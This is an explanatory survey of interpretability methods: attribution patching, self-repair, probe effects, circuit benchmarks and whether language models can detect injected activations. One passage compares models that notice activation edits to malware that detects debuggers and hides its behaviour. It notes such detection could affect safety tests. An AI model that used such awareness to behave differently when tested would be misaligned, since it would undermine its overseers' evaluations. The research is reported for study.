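Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by measuring how quickly the slope changes. For a change *δ* in an activation, they calculate

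estimated effect = gradient · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*H**δ*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of *M*. If *M* = *a*² and *a* changes from 1 to 3, the gradient alone predicts an increase of 4, and the second term adds the missing 4. The calculation takes one extra backward pass for each component.

This does not help with *m* = max(0, *a* − 1), because at *a* = 0 both the slope and the curvature are zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into steps and repeat the calculation at each one. With five steps from 0 to 3, the estimate is 1.8.

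They compared these methods with real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task about Mary and John, and "facts" is factual recall:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients |
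|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not tested |

The best corrections work well for names in most models, but large errors remain for factual recall. In Pythia 410M, the one-step curvature correction more than doubles the error because the activation change is too large for it. Zhang and Wang state elsewhere that one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but the reduction is that large in only one of these 14 comparisons, and at most 62 per cent in the others where it helps.

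Unlike EAP-IG, their integrated gradients follow a separate path for each head. They estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with at least eight billion parameters, so they did not run it. They also left out AtP\* because it divides the network into different units, so their results do not show which method is more accurate.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to a patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the patched component's nonlinear function made the estimates much worse.

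Large errors in estimated effect size do not always change the ranking much. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the names task. Head 4.11 ranked seventh by true effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

Researchers can also use real patches to measure and correct errors in the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components on one prompt, find the median error, and adjust the remaining estimates by that amount. In Gemma 2 9B, this gave 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time to run real patches on the components with the largest estimates.

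The improvement was greater for average effects over many prompts, because attribution patching tends to misjudge a given component in the same direction. Correcting for each attention head's usual error reduced the error in factual recall by 75 to 79 per cent. It takes a few thousand further prompts to recover the computation spent on the initial patches. Two of the three researchers also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, so the two sets of results are not independent.

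### Gradients through programs

Program analysts have also used gradients. Some fuzzers, which test programs with altered inputs, train a neural network to imitate a program's behaviour and use the network's gradients to choose which input bytes to change. Ryan and colleagues instead calculate approximate gradients through the program's own operations. They took the idea partly from deep learning, where researchers already used gradients to explain outputs and find inputs that cause errors.

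Most operations on whole numbers have no ordinary gradient. Ryan and colleagues' tool instead tries up to five nearby inputs for each operation and calculates a slope from the change in its output. The distance between these inputs depends on the gradient so far. In the three-line program, 2*x* has a gradient of 2, so the tool tests "& 1" on numbers two apart. These numbers are all even, so the result is always 0. The gradient of *a* is therefore 0, and the tool correctly reports no influence. The gradient of *b* is also 0, but here the tool misses a dependence, as taint tracking does, because it does not follow influence through branches.

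They built this method into a modified version of DataFlowSanitizer and tested both on seven programs. Precision is the share of reported influences that were real, and recall is the share of real influences that the tool reported. These are four of the results:

| Program | Taint precision | Taint recall | Gradient precision | Gradient recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| djpeg | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
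| strip | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| xmllint | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| mutool | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

In all seven programs, using gradients produced far fewer false influences than taint tracking but missed more real ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by an average of 20 points out of 100. Rounding every gradient to 0 or 1 lowered the score for every program, so the sizes of the gradients helped the tool detect whether an influence existed.

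Ryan and colleagues also used the sizes of gradients to find bugs. They changed the input bytes with the largest gradients and found 22 bugs, 20 of which developers confirmed. A similar search with taint labels found 15 of the 22. It chose among the labelled bytes at random because the labels did not rank them. In djpeg, a gradient of about 2,000 led them to a byte that could cause an arithmetic overflow.

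Calculating gradients took on average only 3 per cent longer than taint tracking for a single input byte. But the prototype follows one byte at a time, so a file of 1,000 bytes requires 1,000 runs. It cannot simply work backwards from the output like a network's backward pass, because it needs the gradient from earlier operations to choose which inputs to test. The prototype also adds its code during compilation, so analysing a program without its source code would require a version based on dynamic binary instrumentation, which Ryan and colleagues considered possible but did not build.

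## When observing or altering a system changes its behaviour

Debuggers and tracing tools can slow down parts of a program, and some programs behave differently as a result. This is an example of the probe effect, a change in a system's behaviour caused by observing it. A hook that only reads activations does not normally affect a forward pass. But when researchers alter activations, the rest of the network can respond in ways that hide what they wanted to measure.

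### Bugs that vanish under a debugger

Suppose two threads of a program each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. Each thread reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If one thread finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7. If both read it before either writes, both write 6, and the program loses one of the additions. The gap between reading and writing may last only a few nanoseconds, so this rarely happens.

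To find the bug, a programmer makes one thread print a message before it reads the counter. Printing takes so long that the other thread has usually finished by then, so the counter ends at 7 and the bug seems to have gone. Printing the message between the read and the write would make the bug show up more often. Testers sometimes add random delays to a program to make such faults more likely to appear.

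Programmers call a bug that disappears or changes when someone examines it a heisenbug, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Timing is one cause, and memory corruption is another. According to a definition from the Hacker's Lexicon that Orthlieb (1994) posted online, nine out of ten heisenbugs in C come from code that corrupts memory, though the figure is probably not a measurement. Cleve and Zeller's sorting program illustrates the mechanism. Its output depended on whatever number came after the list in memory, and adding a variable or running the program under a debugger can change that number.

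Record and replay removes part of the problem, because examining a replayed run does not change the order of events. But recording can hide the bug, because rr runs only one thread at a time. The two threads can lose an addition only if rr switches between them after a read and before the matching write.

Some copy-protected and malicious programs are written to check for a debugger and, if one is present, to stop or do only harmless things. The analyst then accurately records behaviour that an ordinary user would never see.

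### Why reading activations leaves them unchanged

Each layer of a transformer computes its output from its input and parameters, regardless of how long the earlier layers took. If a hook copies a vector and returns nothing, the next layer receives the same numbers as it would without the hook, so the hook does not change the model's output.

Reading a model's activations usually doesn't change its computation, but the surrounding software can cause exceptions. Reading attention weights may require switching off fused kernels, which alters rounding. On a shared server, a slow hook could also alter rounding by changing which requests the server processes together. A hook can also change the computation by accident if it edits the tensor it receives instead of a copy.

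### Self-repair after ablation

Suppose a network's output is max(*A*, *B*), and components *A* and *B* both equal 1. As with an OR gate, setting either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who zeroed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

In this example, *B* does the same thing whether or not *A* is present. In self-repair, later parts of the network change their outputs after a removal, which makes up for some of the loss. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name movers, "backup" heads that had done little began to raise the logit of the right name, and the negative name movers lowered it less.

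*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour for whole attention layers during factual recall, where removing one layer caused another to increase its effect. This was surprising because nobody removes layers during ordinary use, so being able to compensate for their loss seems to waste parameters.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on general text. They started with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token when the unembedding matrix reads it from the residual stream. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

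self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and replacing its output removes that whole effect, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested the removal of each attention head in Pythia 1B on a million tokens and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that components after them compensated for their removal, but the amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

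Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding matrix. The network divides the residual stream vector by a scale factor *S* that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network tends to shorten the vector, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and every other component counts for more:

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

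Suppose *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head's direct effect was 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. Removing a head leaves these neurons with less to erase, so the logit recovers. A few neurons accounted for most of this effect on any one prompt, but they differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

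### A response that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair can come from computation the network already does when nothing is ablated. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6 times whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 0.4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 0.6, although the neuron has followed the same rule throughout. On this account, the network has no spare capacity reserved for failures, which would resolve the puzzle about wasted parameters.

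A neuron that switched on only when the head was missing could produce the same measurement. To tell these explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. They gave four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons along a scale *λ*, on which 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later neuron or other direction contributed to the right answer:

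contribution = *c* + *γλ*

Here *c* is a constant. A negative slope *γ* means that the later component opposes the core neurons. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at *λ* = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well (*R*² was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), whereas a switch would have produced a bend. In GPT-2 small's task about Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

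This is good evidence that some self-repair is opposition already present in the unaltered model. It is weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because the main experiment covers one task and the researchers selected the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsehood. In their tests, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response. This does not rule out Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because removing a head shortens the residual stream, which swapping one natural value for another does not necessarily do.

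The same scale shows that setting an activation to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for true statements and 5 for false ones, so that 4 favours neither answer. Setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement moves it further from 4 in the "true" direction, to *λ* = 4, which strengthens the signal. On a false statement, the same change gives *λ* = −4, well past a complete reversal.

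A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does little in an ordinary run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing the main circuit first and then testing what remains, to find components that an ordinary sweep misses. In the example with max(*A*, *B*), removing *B* has no effect at first but reduces the output from 1 to 0 once *A* is gone. This shows only what *B* can do without *A*, so a researcher still needs other evidence of what *B* does when *A* is present.

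### Asking a model whether its activations were altered

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report changes to their own activations. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In some trials, he added the concept's vector to the residual stream, starting just before the question.

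An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The same vectors did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

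Most trials failed. Weak injections often had no visible effect, and strong ones produced nonsense. In one trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent. These rates are higher than Lindsey's partly because they include answers that name the wrong concept. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time and Llama at most 12.9 per cent. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what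 it is.

Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. A model with a true false-positive rate of almost 10 per cent could still produce no false positives in 30 trials.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the injected vector before asking the question, so Qwen2.5 Coder 32B could use only the keys and values stored from earlier in the conversation. With a basic prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent. Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers showed a strong "yes" that faded in the last few layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document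 reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

Training affects whether a model's answer reflects an injection into its activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered yes about 40 per cent of the time before post-training, whether or not there was an injection. After post-training, it reported 10.8 per cent of injections and gave no false positives. Removing the direction in its activations that causes refusals raised the detection rate to 63.8 per cent and the false positive rate to 7.3 per cent. The paper traces the reports to features that respond to an injection and suppress later features that promote the answer "No".

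### What the reports show

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this explains the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where injections raised the model's tendency to answer "yes" just as much for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" It explains less in larger models. At one of the better settings for Qwen3 235B, Lederman and Mahowald found that the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of usable answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. The model reported its own injections more often than this, but both rates are high enough to make a single "yes" hard to interpret.

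Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection into the model's activations also put the model in an unusual state. To separate the two, they added trials with a strange prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", and no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular.

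Models that process images can make the opposite mistake. In one condition of *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model listed the injected concept among the things it had seen in 49 per cent of trials and correctly reported it as an injected thought in 2.7 per cent.

Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot show that a model is introspecting. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long might be right every time, but few people would call it introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them.

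Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, provide evidence against a rule based only on length. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position or say that nothing had been injected. Three models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials on average. With random vectors of the same length, they did so less often than the 10 per cent expected by chance. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that two vectors of the same length can disrupt the model by different amounts.

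Zou and colleagues also selected the concepts that each model located best, and the results depended on how they labelled the positions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

Activation patching identified "gate" heads, which influence whether the model reports a position, and "router" heads in a later layer, which influence which position it reports. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run.

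This shows that an alteration can affect the answer through specific components. It does not settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about what introspection requires. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues also require evidence that the model represents its own state as a state, separately from the process that uses it.

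### Comparison with programs that detect debuggers

A program can check for a debugger and respond to it even when the debugger has changed none of the program's data. A model can respond to a hook only if the hook alters its activations, because a hook that only reads leaves them all the same. In these experiments, the researchers also told the model that injections were possible and asked about them. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

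Zeller's experiment on GCC is a closer parallel. GCC stopped with an error about inconsistent state because HOWCOME's mixed state failed GCC's ordinary consistency checks, not because GCC was checking for a debugger. The results of Singh and colleagues are compatible with something similar in language models, except that any such checks arose during training rather than being written by someone.

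Further training can make the reports much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models trained to detect injected concepts caught up to 95.5 per cent of injections of concepts they had not seen in training, with no false positives in unaltered runs. Yet on a test of factual questions, these models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to the injections than before the training. A malicious program that detects a debugger can hide its usual behaviour, but these models were no better at resisting the alterations they could detect. Researchers who alter a model's activations during a safety test still cannot assume that the model is unable to detect the change.

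## What complete access to activations leaves unexplained

A researcher with an open model can read and overwrite every activation as often as needed. Neuroscientists have never had such access to a brain, and many believe that a lack of data is the main obstacle to understanding one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this belief on a processor, which engineers already understand and a simulator can expose completely.

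### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

The processor was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 main transistors and built a simulator that records the state of each one, which generates about 1.5 GB of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator and treated each game as a behaviour, like a task an animal performs in a laboratory.

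They first damaged the chip one transistor at a time, in the way that neuroscientists study brain lesions. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game:

| Effect of damaging the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

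The chip's transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two bits, and each game needs a slightly different set of them to start. A neuroscientist might wrongly infer from the second row that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors", a finding that would probably not generalise to a fourth game.

The recordings were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons respond to light, but the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. The researchers also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which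 holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

One analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are real parts of the design, but knowing they exist explains little about how the processor computes.

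Jonas and Kording compared these results with what students learn about processors. A processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends values from the registers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

The experiment has limits, several of which Jonas and Kording point out. Brains differ from processors in many ways, and the simulator was so slow that they recorded only the games starting up. Each game also uses many operations at once, and they expected lesions to be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation. They also thought that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

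Activation patching avoids some of these problems by comparing similar prompts and inserting values from real runs, so the experiment does not show that patching would fail on a 6502. Its finding that Donkey Kong cannot start without a certain transistor shows that a correct causal claim can explain almost nothing.

### Values without variables

Suppose an analyst tries state replacement on the 6502. A register holds 7 in one run and 8 in the other, or 00000111 and 00001000 in binary. Copying only the fourth bit from the right, from the second run into the first, gives 00001111, or 15, which appeared in neither run. Copying all eight bits gives 8. The experiment makes sense only if the analyst already knows that the eight bits form one number.

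Olah considers this division of memory into variables essential to understanding a program. He thinks a program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

Even when an analyst knows where a variable begins and ends, its bytes can have several meanings. The four bytes 0, 0, 128 and 63 could be the whole number 1,065,353,216, the decimal number 1.0, or two shorter whole numbers, 0 and 16,256. The analyst can usually tell which is meant from the instructions that use the bytes, because processors have different instructions for whole numbers and decimals.

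The operations in a network give much less help, because most of them are matrix multiplications, which work equally well in any coordinate system. Suppose a layer produces the vector (3, 1) and the next layer reads it with the weights (1, 1), which gives 3 + 1 = 4. Rotating both clockwise by 45 degrees turns the vector into (2.83, −1.41) and the weights into (1.41, 0), but the result is still 4. A hook on GPT-2's residual stream therefore supplies all 768 numbers without showing which combinations of them are meaningful.

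It is unclear what researchers should look for. Some define a feature as any function of the input. Olah objects that a mixture such as "car and cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, but admits that this is vague. In transformers without MLPs, researchers can avoid the problem by describing every operation in terms of the input tokens and output logits, which they already understand. This doesn't work for most language models, because they have MLPs.

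### Few landmarks

An analyst can use the Windows function MessageBoxA to find Photoshop's serial-number check because programs have to follow published rules when they call Windows functions. A transformer's layers exchange vectors only with each other, and training does not require those vectors to follow a documented format.

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona also recommends looking for clues by imagining how the programmer would have solved the problem. No programmer chose the algorithms in a language model, so guesses based on human habits may be wrong. Yona is confident that analysts can eventually understand even deliberately obfuscated programs. For example, a program must decrypt any encrypted code before running it, and the analyst can read it then. A network has no comparable step that makes its computation easier to read.

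In the same notes, Nanda suggests that researchers create their own landmarks. They would train a small model on a simple version of some behaviour, work out how it performs the task, and then search for the same pattern in a large model. He regards a match as useful but not rigorous evidence.

Researchers already know a few recurring patterns. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the task about Mary and John, where they help detect the repeated name rather than predict the word that followed it. A researcher who recognised the pattern would know where these heads attend, but would still have to find out how later heads use the result.

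### Inputs that nobody ran

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 7 × 10⁶⁵ different prompts of 14 tokens, so caching and patching can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but Olah, who once favoured studying only realistic inputs, came to think that even those vary in too many ways. In a photograph, for example, almost any object could be entering the frame from any side.

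Random sampling gives some assurance that a behaviour is rare. If the behaviour never occurs in *n* randomly chosen prompts, its true frequency is probably below 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). After 10,000 prompts without a failure, a researcher could conclude that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of similar prompts cause one, which still allows about 300 failures in a million prompts. Random sampling also offers no protection against someone who searches for a prompt that causes a failure.

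Software testers have the same problem, but they can measure which instructions their tests have executed. If a program deletes files only on 1 January, a test in June will show that the deletion code has not run, and a programmer can read the condition that controls it. A standard transformer uses all its layers on every prompt, so a single test gives complete coverage of this kind. Researchers can look for neurons that have stayed inactive, but a neuron's weights do not give a readable description of the prompts that would activate it. A harmful response could also come from an unusual combination of neurons that have each been active before.

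Olah proposes understanding a model's parameters, and that understanding would apply to every prompt. But a parameter describes how one activation affects another, so a researcher can interpret it only after learning what those activations represent.

### Where to find a fact and where to change it

Interpretability researchers often try to confirm that they have found the right component by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which replaces a fact by editing one MLP's weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer is best to edit.

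They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then used ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer, repeating the edit separately at nine different layers. They measured success from the probability of the false answer:

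rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If an edit raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, layers with larger tracing effects should have higher rewrite scores. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain statistically:

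| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others. That leaves little for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

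Tracing helped most when the editing task resembled it, with noise added to the subject and the model trained to give the right answer anyway. Even then, editing one early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results. The same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success appeared in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

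Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing measures where information about a fact is present during a forward pass, which is a different question from where an edit would be most effective. All the layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute.

If an online shop shows the wrong price, a programmer can correct the database or add a line to the code that displays the page. The second repair works, but it doesn't show that the wrong price came from the display code. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit to a network can work through a dormant pathway.

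Causal tracing still has some use despite these results. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the subject's last token is important, and ROME works better at that token than at others. They tested only short English statements of fact and models of up to six billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of text or larger models.

### When programmers receive a list of suspects

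People who debug software also need to know more than where a fault is. Researchers usually evaluated fault-finding tools by how high they ranked the faulty statement. This assumes that a programmer reads the list in order and recognises the fault on sight, like Cleve and Zeller's ideal programmer. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested these assumptions on people.

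Parnin and Orso compared students who had a ranked list of suspicious program statements with students who used an ordinary debugger. They recruited 34 graduate students from software engineering courses at Georgia Tech, some of whom had worked in industry. The students had to find and repair two faults, one that made the square blocks in a 2,403-line Tetris game rotate incorrectly and another in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML.

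The researchers expected the list to help more on harder problems, but it helped the more experienced students work faster on an easy task and gave them no advantage on a harder one. Most of the students searched the list for statements that fitted their own guess about the fault instead of reading it in order, so moving the faulty statement a few places up may make little difference.

Parnin and Orso call their study preliminary, and two faults and a group of students are a small basis for general conclusions. Even so, the paper received an award for its impact ten years after publication, according to ISSTA's *Automated Debugging* (2021). After the study, Orso helped develop Enlighten, which *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents as an answer to unrealistic assumptions about programmers. Enlighten begins with the same kind of statistical ranking but uses feedback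 from the programmer during the search.

Parnin and Orso also describe a more successful experiment with a tool called Whyline, which lets a programmer click on part of a program's display and ask a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?" Whyline shows the statements responsible, and the programmer can ask further questions about them. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those with only a traditional debugger. Whyline also locates code, but it does so in answer to the programmer's questions.

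A ranking of attention heads also doesn't show what the heads carry. After patching led Wang and colleagues to the four heads in layers 7 and 8, they had to form two hypotheses about what those heads carry before they could design an experiment to find out.

### Several explanations for the same network

Further experiments may leave more than one explanation. For example, suppose a logic gate produces a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the gate computes AND. If a high voltage means "false", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. An engineer can look up the convention, but a researcher studying a neuron in the middle of a network can only infer it from how the neuron's output is used, and the components that use that output may be just as ambiguous.

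Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks that compute simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. They found that:

- several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour;
- one circuit could have several interpretations;
- several algorithms could pass the causal tests for one network;
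- one algorithm could match different parts of the same network's activation space.

These results do not show how many explanations of a large language model would pass the tests, because nobody can list them all. A larger network offers more candidate explanations, but a more complicated task could rule more of them out. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which researchers judge an explanation by several complementary criteria.

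Some ambiguity is harmless. Many C programs could compile to nearly the same binary, and an analyst who reconstructs one of them can often use it without knowing whether it matches the original source. Ambiguity matters when two explanations agree on every test so far but predict different behaviour on a new input.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify a more basic problem with interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They usually restrict this map to linear operations, such as selecting directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is not restricted in this way.

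Suppose every prompt produces a different activation vector. A sufficiently complicated map could use a table to recover the prompt from the vector, then calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After the researcher changes the variable, the map could look up an activation vector that makes the network give the predicted answer. The test would succeed perfectly even if only the map contained the algorithm.

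Restricting the map to linear operations prevents this, but a linear map could miss variables that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complicated the map should be.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which one team added nonlinear steps to a standard method for learning directions. This raised accuracy at the best layer from 64 to 79 per cent in tests that changed the country Llama 3.1 8B associated with a city. Citing Sutter's group, Arad and colleagues warn that the method may have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model. A simple nonlinear step worked about as well as a more powerful one, which is mild evidence against that explanation.

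A researcher could also apply the same method to an untrained network. If the method found the variable there too, finding it in the trained model would be poor evidence that training had produced it.

### Scores for finding circuits

Despite these problems, patching-based methods can narrow a search considerably. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well different methods find circuits and variables. Its tasks include the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

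To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues keep its connections and replace the activations passing through all the others with values from a second prompt that has a different answer. They then calculate

*f* = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where each term is a logit difference. "Full" is the unaltered model, and "empty" is the model with every connection patched. If these are 4 and −3, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.6 has *f* = 5.6/7 = 0.8.

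Each method has to rank the connections, so the benchmark can test circuits of many sizes. If *k* is the proportion of connections in the circuit, the distance from the full model is

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*.

A distance of 0 is best. These are some of the results, where "names" is the task about Mary and John:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science |
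|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

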